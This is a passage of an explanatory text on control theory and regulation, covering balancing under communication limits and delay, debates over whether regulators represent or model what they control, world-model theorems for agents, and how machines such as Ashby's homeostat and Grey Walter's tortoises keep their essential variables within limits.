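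The theorem also assumes that the controller pushes the pendulum without changing how the pendulum responds to gravity. Kapitza's pendulum needs no bits from a sensor because shaking the pivot makes the upright position stable.

### Noise, delay and weak motors

In practice, a machine needs more than the minimum rate because gusts and bumps create new uncertainty. Suppose they add 1 degree each second to the range for the 1 m pendulum. With one 5-bit message per second, the range just before each message settles at about 3.5 degrees instead of shrinking to nothing. With 6 bits, it settles at about 1.6 degrees. Even very long messages can't bring it below 1 degree, because gusts and bumps add that much between one message and the next.

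If gusts have no maximum strength, a limited data rate can't guarantee that the tilt always stays within a fixed range. Nair and Evans's version of the theorem is instead about whether the average squared error stays finite.

A channel can also be noisy. Engineers can usually protect a message from noise by spreading it over a longer transmission, but a controller has little time for that when a pendulum is falling. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that stabilization depends on how many bits the channel can deliver with a reliability that improves quickly enough over time. Each unstable component of the system needs its own reliable stream of messages.

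The motor's strength sets another limit. With a motor limited to 2 m/s², the 1 m machine can recover only while the growing combination is between −11.7 and 11.7 degrees. If messages arrive once a second, an uncertainty of 1 degree grows to fill almost that whole range before the next one, leaving no margin for a shove. Sending the same number of bits in shorter, more frequent messages would be safer. So the Harvey Mudd robot could have failed even if each of its two updates per second carried plenty of bits, because in half a second the tilt of a 1 m pendulum that starts at rest grows to two and a half times its initial size. And if gusts can be arbitrarily strong, one will eventually push the machine past the point where the motor can recover it, however good the sensor is.

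The theorem holds if one counts the information in the timing of messages as well as in their contents. In *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018), two propellers kept a real pendulum upright. Its instability created 10.56 bits of uncertainty per second, as much as a simple pendulum about 18 cm long, but the messages contained only 8.66 bits per second. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had become wrong by a certain amount, so a message's arrival time also provided information, and silence meant that the estimate was still good. This works only with short delays, because an unpredictable delay obscures when the sensor sent the message. For the 8.66-bit result, the delay limit was 6 milliseconds. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019), which describes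 itself as the first practical examination of data-rate theorems, also reports rates below the supposed minimum when delays are small.

### Whether the Watt governor represents speed

None of these results depends on the form of the information. A balancing machine has a separate sensor and motor, but in the Watt governor the same pair of weighted arms registers the engine's speed and moves the steam valve. If the arms are 30 cm long and spin steadily at 60 turns a minute, they hang at about 34 degrees from the vertical, and at 70 turns a minute they rise to about 53 degrees. The angle therefore carries information about the speed, but philosophers disagree about whether it also *represents* the speed, in the sense of standing in for it.

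Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that Watt's governor controls an engine's speed without representing it. He compared it with an imaginary computer-controlled governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve and moves it, using numbers that stand for speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the arms, the valve and the engine all change continuously and together. Van Gelder wanted to show that thinking, too, might work without internal representations.

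Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied to four of van Gelder's arguments. The first was that nobody mentions representations when explaining how the governor works. Bechtel answered that the usual explanation relies on a representation without using the word. A spinning flywheel cannot directly open or close a valve, so Watt added the arms to convert its speed into a form the valve linkage could use.

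Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but held that the governor also contains a user of the information. On his account, representation requires something represented, something that stands in for it, and a process that uses the stand-in because of the information it carries. In the governor, these roles are filled by the flywheel's speed, the arms and the valve. A rock that warms in the sun also carries information about the weather, but no part of the rock uses it.

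Van Gelder also denied that the correlation holds, because the arms lag whenever the speed changes. Bechtel took this to show only that the arms can be wrong, as any representation can. Bechtel borrowed an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that a radiation alarm would still represent leaks even if every alarm it gave were false, because detecting leaks is its function.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the governor's arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour, a relationship too subtle to describe as one simply standing for the other. Bechtel saw no conflict, since a stand-in can help to change the thing it stands for. A balancing machine's tilt reading, for example, helps to change the machine's tilt.

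Bechtel's arguments are stronger if a representation is just a state that carries information for a part that uses it. But that is a modest standard, and he called the governor's representation very low-level. The philosopher Alistair Isaac thinks that opponents of representation have relied too much on intuitions about such simple devices, and proposes analog computers as a better comparison. His example is the MONIAC, a machine that modelled a national economy with flowing water, whose levels stood for sums of money held elsewhere. The governor's arms can't stand in for an engine that isn't connected to them. Even when they are connected, their angle shows roughly how fast the engine is turning now and doesn't predict its speed after the valve has taken effect.

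## When a regulator needs prediction or a model

Every regulator acts on information that is slightly out of date. A small balancing robot needs only a few milliseconds to read its sensors and change the speed of its wheels, but someone balancing a stick on a fingertip takes about a quarter of a second to respond to what they see. If the delay is too long, feedback makes errors worse, and the regulator needs to estimate what has happened since its last reading. Some cyberneticists made the stronger claim that any good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

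### Why a late correction fails

Suppose a balancing machine is leaning forward and its wheels drive forward to bring it upright. If its readings are 0.2 seconds old, they still show a forward lean as the machine passes upright. The wheels keep driving forward, and the machine tips backward. The correction for the backward lean is also late, so each swing can be larger than the one before.

If τ is the total delay, the equation of motion becomes

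θ″ = (g/l)θ − Kpθ(t − τ) − Kdθ′(t − τ).

For a short delay, the old tilt θ(t − τ) is roughly θ − τθ′. The proportional term then has an extra part, Kpτθ′, which pushes the machine in the direction it is already moving. The derivative gain Kd must be larger than Kpτ to outweigh this push. Raising Kd only helps up to a point, because the measured tilting speed is also delayed.

To find the longest delay the machine can tolerate, suppose its gains are exactly on the boundary between swings that die away and swings that grow. The machine then sways by a constant amount at some angular frequency ω. Putting this motion into the equation gives

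Kp = (g/l + ω²) cos ωτ and Kdω = (g/l + ω²) sin ωτ.

On a chart of Kp against Kd, these values trace a curve. The gains that keep the machine upright lie between this curve and the line Kp = g/l, where the correction is only just strong enough to match gravity. *Dynamics of Simple Balancing Models with State Dependent Switching Control* (2011) describes the region between them as roughly D-shaped and explains that it shrinks to a point at a critical delay. For slow swaying, cos ωτ is about 1 − ω²τ²/2, so

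Kp ≈ g/l + ω²(1 − gτ²/2l).

The curve bulges out past the line only if the bracket is positive. The bracket reaches zero when

τ = √(2l/g),

and from that delay on, no pair of gains works. For a machine 1 m tall, the limit is about 0.45 seconds.

The range of workable gains becomes very narrow well before the delay reaches its limit. The gains in the earlier examples, 25.8 and 8, fail once the delay passes about 0.16 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, Kp must be between 9.8 and about 18.8. At 0.4 seconds, it must be between 9.8 and 9.97, which is hardly practical for a machine whose load can change, for example when the rider picks up a bag.

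### Balancing a stick on a fingertip

The same limit applies to people, if they balance a stick by responding to its tilt and tilting speed. A uniform stick falls like a simple pendulum two thirds as long, as *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) explains in its model of the task. If L is the length of the stick, replacing l with 2L/3 gives a longest delay of √(4L/3g). Turned around, the shortest stick that someone with a delay of τ can balance is

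L = 3gτ²/4.

For a delay of 0.23 seconds, that is about 0.39 m. Because the delay is squared, small differences in it matter. Someone with a delay of 0.20 seconds could manage 0.29 m, while someone with 0.26 seconds would need 0.50 m.

*Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* describes an experiment in which six people aged 8 to 52 tried to balance sticks of 39 cm and 62 cm. By the formula, the longer stick allows a delay of up to 0.29 seconds and the shorter one up to 0.23 seconds. The experimenters excluded three of the six, who still couldn't keep a stick up for more than 20 seconds after two hours of training. The subjects practised for 14 hours over ten days, and their skill increased. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* claims that they improved even though their nervous systems couldn't predict the movement. But practice could improve either a person's gains or their predictions, so the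 improvement alone doesn't show which had changed.

Adding an artificial delay gives a better test. In *Virtual stick balancing*, subjects practised balancing a 5 m stick on a computer, and the experimenters then searched for the shortest stick each subject could balance. A subject succeeded at a given length by keeping the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five tries. The experimenters changed the length by 1 m after the first set of tries, then halved the size of the change each time until it was about 6 cm. They repeated the search with added delays of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. If the formula applies to the virtual stick, a person who uses delayed proportional-derivative feedback and has a natural delay of 0.23 seconds could not balance a stick shorter than 2.06 m with an added delay of 0.3 seconds. Anyone who balanced a much shorter stick would have to be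 doing something other than this kind of feedback.

Balancing a longer stick is weak evidence of prediction. A 90 cm stick allows a delay of 0.35 seconds, so an ordinary reaction time is short enough without prediction. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, studied 31 people balancing a stick of this length, six with many days of practice and 25 with one day. To test for prediction, they compared the details of the recorded movements with simulations of two controllers, one using delayed feedback and one predicting the present state.

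How long someone can balance a stick is also a poor guide to their reaction delay. In *Balancing with Vibration*, Milton, Ohira and colleagues (2009) had people balance sticks while standing on a platform that shook their fingertips up and down by about 1 mm, 15 to 50 times a second. On average, people balanced the sticks for roughly twice as long, although their reaction delay was no shorter. The shaking was much too weak to hold the stick up the way shaking holds up Kapitza's pendulum. At 50 Hz, the fingertip would reach about 0.3 m per second, while holding up even a 39 cm stick this way would take more than 2 m per second.

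The formula may not strictly apply to skilled people, because it assumes that they correct the stick continuously. According to *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*, skilled fingers alternate between moving very little and making large corrections. So the experiments show that simple delayed feedback doesn't fully explain how people balance the stick, but they don't establish that people predict, since people might instead wait for the stick to drift and then act.

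### Estimating the present from past commands

A controller can't get a newer reading than its sensors provide, but it can store the commands it has sent since the last reading. A *forward model* calculates how those commands and gravity should have affected the machine since then.

Suppose the latest reading from a 1 m machine is 0.2 seconds old and shows a tilt of 1 degree and no tilting speed. Gravity alone would by now have increased the tilt to 1.20 degrees and the speed to 2.09 degrees per second. But the controller has also been sending a correction of 20 degrees per second squared for those 0.2 seconds. According to the forward model, the correction has reduced those figures by 0.41 degrees and 4.27 degrees per second, so the machine should now be at 0.79 degrees and moving back toward upright at 2.18 degrees per second.

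With gains of 25.8 and 8, the correction based on the predicted state is 25.8 × 0.79 − 8 × 2.18, or about 3 degrees per second squared. A controller that used the old reading would command 25.8 degrees per second squared and push the machine past upright. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* writes this kind of control as ordinary delayed feedback plus a weighted sum of the commands sent during the delay.

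The best-known design of this kind is the *Smith predictor*, named after the engineer Otto Smith. Wonham (2018) cites it in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* as an early use of an internal model. The controller runs a model alongside the real process and responds to the model's output, which has no delay. When each late measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's output for the same moment and corrects for the difference. This suits a process that is stable without control, such as a shower whose hot water takes ten seconds to arrive. A model of an upright pendulum can't be left running this way, because any small error would grow about 23-fold each second. The controller has to restart the calculation from each new measurement, as in the example above.

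If the forward model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, the estimate always matches the present state, so the limit of √(2l/g) no longer applies. But a shove in the last 0.2 seconds is missing from both the old reading and the stored commands. If the motor can recover from an effective tilt of up to 11.7 degrees (the tilt plus an allowance for tilting speed), a shove that produces an effective tilt of more than about 6.3 degrees is too large to recover from, because the effective tilt will pass 11.7 degrees before the controller gets any reading of the shove. With a delay of half a second, that threshold falls to about 2.4 degrees.

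A wrong model can also make the machine fall. Suppose the wheels slip and deliver only half of each correction. In the example, the true tilt is then about 1.00 degrees and the machine has almost stopped moving. The forward model still predicts a tilt of 0.79 degrees and a rapid return to upright, so the controller sends a correction of 3 when it should send about 25. The wheels deliver only half of the 3, which is far too little to overcome gravity. With these gains and this delay, the machine falls whenever its wheels deliver less than about two thirds of what the model assumes.

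Plain delayed feedback with the same gains has the opposite result. At full strength the machine falls, because the 0.2-second delay is longer than the 0.16 seconds those gains can tolerate. At half strength the effective gains are 12.9 and 4, which tolerate a delay of about 0.26 seconds, so the machine stays up. A predictor is therefore useful only if its model is reasonably accurate.

### What counts as prediction

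The word "prediction" can refer to a derivative term, a forward model or a comparison of possible futures. These need very different machinery.

A derivative term extends the present trend in a straight line. With a proportional gain of 25.8 and a derivative gain of 8, the controller's command equals a proportional response to the tilt the machine would have 0.31 seconds later (8/25.8) if its tilting speed stayed constant. The calculation leaves out gravity and the controller's own actions.

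A forward model includes the effects of gravity and of past commands. But the controller described above uses the model only to estimate the present state, and then applies a fixed rule. It doesn't predict what would happen if it acted differently.

To compare possible futures, a system has to run its model once for each course of action before acting, then choose the action with the best result. A delivery robot approaching a kerb might predict that it would tip over at its present speed, stop short if it braked, and get down safely if it took the ramp. Behaviour doesn't reliably show whether a system has done this, since Powers's simulated cart and the spider *Portia* both make detours without planning them.

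The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called a system *anticipatory* if it contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. The kerb-avoiding robot fits this definition, but a derivative term on its own fits only if extrapolating in a straight line counts as using a model.

A regulator can sometimes act before an error occurs without a model that predicts events. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body starts producing heat. The cow also has a slower system that responds only after its blood has cooled, which they regard as a reserve. A fixed connection from skin to muscle is enough to produce the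 early response, although that connection may have evolved to reflect how cold air usually leads to cold blood.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby thought they had proved that this kind of early-acting regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They used the game from Ashby's law of requisite variety, but replaced the disturbance with the system's state. A regulator is *optimal* if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

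The main step in the proof shows that an optimal regulator never allows the same state to lead to two different outcomes. Suppose it did, and that outcome A happened 60 per cent of the time overall and outcome B 40 per cent. The regulator could respond to that state slightly more often in the way that gives A. If the split became 70 to 30, the entropy of the outcomes would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator can't have been optimal. Every response it uses in a given state must therefore give the same outcome. Using only one of them would not change the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each state.

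In "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, and they called this relationship a model. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators aren't models in this sense, but called those "unnecessarily complex". By their definition, the model is a pattern in behaviour, so anyone who recorded the states and responses could find it without looking inside the regulator.

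The theorem is much better known than its proof. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports over 1,700 citations of the original paper and notes that people dispute whether it shows what its title claims. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), says the original paper has "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper.

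Wentworth mainly objects that a function from states to responses is much less than people usually mean by a model. The function might just copy the state, or give the same response to every state. A bowl would count, because it "responds" to every position of a marble by keeping the same shape. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, which removes a problem that a model might help solve. Wentworth shows how to drop this assumption, but the result is still only that the regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then chose a response, which it need not actually do.

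Another objection, from a commenter on Wentworth's post, is that low entropy can mean a reliably bad outcome, such as streets that are always full of rubbish because the regulator does nothing. Someone replied that "good" in the paper only means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of the definition, although Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes and only later replace it with entropy.

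Wentworth also worked out when a regulator must store a model. Suppose a robot looks around a room now and will receive a task later. It must do that task as well as possible while storing as little information as it can. If the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the robot has learned about the room could change the best way to do at least one of them, it has to keep everything it has learned about the room and discard everything else. The stored information is then equivalent to a list of probabilities for each arrangement of the room, given what the robot saw.

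In this version, the model is a physical part of the robot, since something has to hold the information between looking and acting. The conditions are demanding, and a balancing machine doesn't meet them because it always has the same task and uses each reading almost as soon as it arrives.

### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham developed a more specific result in control engineering, called the *internal model principle*. Wonham says informally that a good controller includes a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow.

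The integral term that holds a balancing machine at its reference angle in a steady wind is a simple example of a model. Even when the error is zero, the controller must keep producing a correction to counter the wind. The integral term supplies this correction because its total stays constant while the error is zero, and that constant total models the wind's constant push.

If the wind rises and falls smoothly every eight seconds, an integral term always lags behind. The controller needs a part that can oscillate by itself with the same period, such as a stored quantity v that obeys

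v″ = −ω²v + error,

where ω is the wind's angular frequency. While there is an error, it changes the size and timing of the oscillation. Once v matches the wind, the error disappears and v carries on oscillating. If the wind's period changes to ten seconds, the oscillator no longer fits and some error remains.

Wonham sets out the argument's conditions for systems that move in steps. The regulation must eventually be perfect, whatever state the system starts in. The controller must use error feedback, meaning that nothing outside drives it while the error is zero. And the outside signal must affect the controller's state, so that different outside conditions produce different controller states. Under these conditions, the controller's own movement at zero error faithfully copies the outside system's movement. Wonham adds that error feedback is necessary if the regulation has to remain perfect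 when the parts of the system vary slightly.

A proportional controller doesn't meet the first condition, but Wonham points out that a high loop gain can make its error small without an internal model. A designer who can accept an error of half a degree therefore doesn't need such a model. The principle is also of little use against shoves from passers-by, because no simple rule generates them and so no controller can cancel them perfectly.

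In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues find one of these assumptions hard to justify. They also note that the controller in the theorem has no influence on the "environment", which Wonham once called a convenient fiction that stands in for disturbances. Within its limits, though, the principle gives the clearest case of a model as a physical part, because an engineer can identify the integrator or oscillator, and removing it brings the error back.

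### A model as an observer's interpretation

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) derives a result close to Conant and Ashby's slogan from almost no assumptions, but it changes what "having a model" means. It starts with an agent, an environment and a *good set*, the combined states of the two that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of states that the system never leaves once inside.

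A thermostat meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees might, once it is running normally, have the heater on only while the room is between 19 and 22 degrees and off only while it is between 20 and 25. An observer can then treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 25. Whenever the heater switches, the attributed belief changes to another that is true at that moment.

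Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The observer assigns each of the regulator's internal states a belief, which is a set of conditions the environment might be in. After each action and sensor reading, the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would, though they may lose some detail. The regulator's goal is satisfied in every condition it "believes" possible. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in steps, and the regulator needn't be able to observe its whole environment.

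The theorem applies even to a doorstop. An observer can attribute to a doorstop the belief that the door is within the range it allows. The doorstop has only one state, so this "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. At the other extreme is a detective who eliminates suspects one by one and whose beliefs depend on every clue. The researchers expect many simple organisms and robots to fall in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

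They say that such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how to read its states. Someone else could make different choices about the same thermostat. The choices aren't arbitrary, because the beliefs attributed to the thermostat must fit how it behaves, but that fit doesn't show that any part of the thermostat represents the room.

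The integrator and the oscillator also fit this scheme. Baltieri and colleagues show that any controller with an internal model in the engineers' sense can also be interpreted as a reasoner with changing beliefs. The reasoning is very limited, because once regulation is perfect, the beliefs advance like a clock and no observation affects them.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A doorstop keeps one door open, and a thermostat holds one room at one temperature. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals, and proves that their choices reveal how their surroundings work.

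Suppose a robot is on a slippery floor, and its "drive" command moves it to the next tile seven times in ten. A researcher gives it a choice between two goals for the next 100 uses of the command: move at most k times, or move more than k times. The robot must first turn left for one goal or right for the other, which shows the researcher its choice. If k is 50, a competent robot chooses "more than k", because it will probably move about 70 times. If k is 90, it chooses "at most k". By trying different values of k, the researcher finds that the choice switches at around 70 and can conclude, without opening the robot or measuring the floor, that the command works about 70 per cent of the time.

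The same procedure can estimate the probability P that any given action in any given state leads to any other state. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.007 when n is 10,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have more accurate information about its surroundings, even if it fails fairly often.

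The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The original version also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. Agents that choose partly at random must therefore still learn about their environment, although for them the proof needs δ to be below a half and the estimates are less accurate.

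The requirement that an agent be competent at every goal is much harder to meet. Richens and colleagues trained agents that did not meet it, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee was of no use for them. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment.

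Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't contain a model of this kind. Its choices can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. The main theorem also doesn't cover a machine whose only task is to stay upright, because such a machine never has to choose between goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, since the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that this can't be true of agents that handle a wide range of long tasks, but their result doesn't apply to simpler robots.

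Richens and colleagues' kind of model is a pattern that someone can recover from behaviour. It is more informative than Conant and Ashby's because it gives the environment's actual probabilities and a constant response can't produce it. It depends less on the observer than Virgo and colleagues' version, since anyone who asks the same questions of the same agent gets the same probabilities. But the information may be spread throughout the rule that selects the agent's actions, with no separate part that predicts anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing one. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the information is there but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could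 pass all their tests without comparing possible futures before it acts.

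## From holding a state to preserving oneself

A thermostat regulates the temperature of its room, but it does not measure the state of the wiring, sensor and electricity supply it depends on. Even with a perfect model of the room, it would do nothing to stop a mouse gnawing through its cable. If its insulation starts to melt, it keeps switching the heater on and off until the circuit fails.

*Self-preservation* is action by which a system keeps its own working parts and supplies within the limits it needs. To do this, the system must regulate some of the variables it depends on. It can preserve itself in some respects and not in others. A balancing machine holds its tilt near zero, which prevents a hard fall that might break it, but it balances at full power until its battery is flat, and then falls. A laptop that slows down when its processor gets too hot protects the processor but does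 nothing about damp.

### Essential variables

Ashby used the term *essential variables* for the quantities that must stay within limits for a system to keep working. Examples include body temperature and blood oxygen in a mammal, and battery charge and motor temperature in a robot.

In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) credit Ashby with the idea that these limits form a boundary around all the states in which an organism is alive. In their mathematical version, the organism dies when its state reaches the boundary while still moving outward. They divide the states inside the boundary into those from which the organism would survive indefinitely and those from which it would eventually die.

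Ordinary stability analysis can miss a death because it considers only where a system would finally settle. A diver's blood oxygen would return to normal at the surface, but the diver dies if it falls too low on the way up. The analysis would still put the diver in the basin of attraction of the healthy state, because it includes no boundary beyond which the diver dies. McShaffrey and Beer also distinguish dying, which happens inside the boundary, from death, which is the moment of crossing it. A body reaches the temperature of its surroundings only long after death.

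### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, to show how a system could bring itself back within such limits. He finished it in 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital in England, using four bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force.

Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnet's angle from its central position was the variable to be kept within limits. The angle determined an electric current, which the unit sent to the other three units and back to itself. Coils in each unit combined the incoming currents and turned its magnet. A push on any magnet could therefore move all four.

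The strength and direction of the connections determined whether the magnets returned to the centre. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions that altered its connections, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch didn't move while the unit's magnet stayed within its limits. If the magnet went past a limit, the switch moved to its next position, then moved again every few seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The search ended when they reached one that brought all the magnets back.

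A simplified version with two units shows why changing one connection can be enough. Let x and y be the angles of the two magnets, in degrees, and suppose that

x′ = −x + ay and y′ = −y + bx,

where a and b are the strengths of the two connections and time is in seconds. The angles shrink to zero if ab is less than 1 and run away if it is more than 1. If a and b are both 2, two magnets that each start 1 degree off centre reach 30 degrees after 3.4 seconds. Suppose 30 degrees is the limit and the second unit's switch changes b to −2. The product is now −4, and after another 3 seconds both magnets are within about 2 degrees of the centre. On the way, one of them swings out to 32 degrees, so a switch that moved again immediately would lose a setting that worked.

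Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*. It deals with two types of disturbance (Di Paolo, 2006). Its feedback counteracts an ordinary push on a magnet. If someone reverses one of the connections, the feedback may become positive, and the machine then reorganises its connections until it is stable again. A balancing machine with crossed motor wires cannot reorganise its connections in this way.

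The homeostat's switches change its settings at random, and a setting lasts only if it keeps the magnets within limits. No part of the machine calculates which setting would be good. Di Paolo applied the same principle to a robot that steered toward light, using the activity of each of its artificial neurons as an essential variable. When he swapped the robot's left and right sensors, some neurons' activity left its normal range, which caused their connections to change until the robot could approach the light again.

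Random search becomes slow as the number of parts grows. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each with an even chance of landing in a good position. If all the switches have to start again whenever any of them lands badly, the machine needs about a million tries on average. If each switch stays put once it lands well, it needs about six. A large machine can therefore use Ashby's method only if its parts can settle more or less separately.

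The machine must also survive its failed attempts. A homeostat's magnet can go past its limit many times without harm, so the limit is only a warning. A balancing machine with crossed wires would hit the ground before it had tried many settings. Random rewiring can protect a machine only if the warning limit is far enough inside the fatal one to leave time for several attempts.

The homeostat fails the same test as the thermostat. Nothing in it breaks if a magnet rests against the end of its track, and it can't do anything if someone unplugs it. It shows how a system could keep its essential variables within limits, but Ashby chose which variables counted as essential, and the machine didn't depend on them.

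### Grey Walter's tortoises

At about the same time, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter was building robots that did depend on what they regulated. Elmer and Elsie, built in Bristol in 1948 and 1949, were three-wheeled machines that people called tortoises because of their shells and slow pace. Each had one photocell, two valve amplifiers, relays, a drive motor, a steering motor and a battery.

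With no bright light in view, the steering motor turned slowly while the drive motor ran at half speed. As *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* explains, this made the tortoise move in arcs and swept its photocell around the room. When the photocell detected a bright enough light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove toward it. When the light became too bright, the steering motor started again and turned the tortoise away. If the shell hit something, the motors switched back and forth until the tortoise got past the obstacle.

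Walter put the battery charger in a hutch with a bright lamp inside. A tortoise with a full battery approached the hutch but turned away when it got too close. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer produced a strong enough signal to turn the tortoise away, and the tortoise drove in.

Suppose a tortoise turns away whenever the amplified signal exceeds 10 units, and the lamp produces a signal of 2 units at the door of the hutch. With a full battery, the amplifier multiplies the signal by 6, giving 12 units, and the tortoise turns away. With a weak battery, it might multiply the signal by only 4, giving 8 units, and the tortoise goes in. The falling voltage directly changes how the tortoise responds to light, with no separate battery gauge, much as the arms of a Watt governor both register the engine's speed and move the valve.

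People who tried the arrangement with a surviving tortoise decades later reported that it usually worked, though they gave no count. Walter's first hutch caught fire, possibly because of the charging equipment, and he replaced it.

The tortoise responded to light and could not detect the charger itself, so a similar lamp elsewhere in the room would have attracted it just as well. It also could not measure how far away the hutch was. This hardly mattered in one room, where the hutch was always close, but a robot that travels further can run out of power before it gets back.

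### When to turn back

A robot is ten minutes from its charger and uses 2 watt-hours (Wh) a minute, so it needs 20 Wh to get back. If a fixed alarm sends it home only when its battery drops to 10 Wh, it drives for five minutes and stops halfway.

A robot that predicts how much energy it needs to return multiplies the length of the journey in minutes by 2 Wh and compares the result with its remaining charge. When it is ten minutes away, it turns back at 20 Wh plus a margin. At the same distance, the robot with the fixed alarm would still be working normally at 19 Wh, although it would no longer have enough charge to return. In McShaffrey and Beer's terms, it would be inside the boundary but in a state that leads to crossing it.

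The turning point depends on where the robot is. If it drives straight out with 60 Wh, each minute uses 2 Wh and adds 2 Wh to the energy it needs to get back, so its spare charge falls by 4 Wh a minute. With a margin of 5 Wh, it turns back after 13.75 minutes, when it has 32.5 Wh left and needs 27.5 Wh to get back.

A fixed alarm can also get the robot home if it is set high enough. An alarm at 40 Wh leaves enough charge to return from anywhere within 20 minutes of the charger. But a robot working next to its charger would then stop work with two thirds of its battery unused. Prediction lets the robot use more of its charge without getting stranded.

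The margin covers errors in the prediction. If a headwind raises consumption to 2.5 Wh a minute, the return journey takes 25 Wh and a margin of 5 Wh is just enough. Running out of power ends the robot's working life unless somebody rescues it, so even a small risk on each journey matters over many journeys. Suppose the energy needed for the journey follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 Wh and a standard deviation of 2 Wh. A margin of 4 Wh is enough for about 98 per cent of journeys, but over 100 journeys the robot has about a 90 per cent chance of being stranded at least once. With a margin of 8 Wh, that chance is about 0.3 per cent.

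Energy, sensing and prediction play different roles in the robot's return to its charger. Stored energy moves the robot. If the robot sets off with only 19 Wh, it stops half a minute short of the charger, however good its forecast is. Sensors measure the charge and the distance. If the battery gauge sticks at 40 Wh, the robot stays out until its battery is empty. Prediction uses the two readings to work out when to leave, and without it the robot has to rely on a fixed alarm.

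None of this shows why the robot protects its battery. It may do so only because a flat battery would stop it from delivering parcels.

### Testing which information keeps a system going

The robot may hold plenty of information that doesn't help it get home, such as the colour of every door it has passed. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed a way to find out which information a system needs to survive. They compare how well it lasts normally with how well it lasts after its connection with its surroundings is scrambled.

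The researcher chooses a system, an environment, a period of time and a *starting distribution*, which gives the probability of every combination of system and environment states at the start. The researcher also needs a measure of *viability*, meaning how well the system continues to exist or function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the Shannon entropy of the system's state at the end of the period. A system that could be in almost any state has high entropy and therefore low viability.

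Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would leave it alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate puts the fraction at about 1 in 2 to the power of 46 million. If the entropy is high, the organism is very unlikely to be in one of those arrangements. But a low-entropy state can also be a dead one, so they suggest an alternative measure, the probability that the system is in a viable state. Calculating it requires a list of viable states, which nobody has for a bacterium.

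The intervention breaks the correlation between the system and its environment without changing how common each state of either one is. If p(x, y) is the probability that the system is in state x and the environment in state y, the researcher replaces it with p(x)p(y) and lets events run again. With animals, this would be like moving each one to a place chosen at random from those where the others live. The *value of information* is

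ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

where V is the viability at the end of the period. It can be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

Scrambling all the information shows that some of it mattered, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambles, which merge some states of the environment so that the system can't distinguish them. The *semantic information* is the smallest amount of information that can remain without changing viability. If a system's state specifies which of two equally likely places contains food, and also carries 1,000 bits of irrelevant information, its semantic information is 1 bit.

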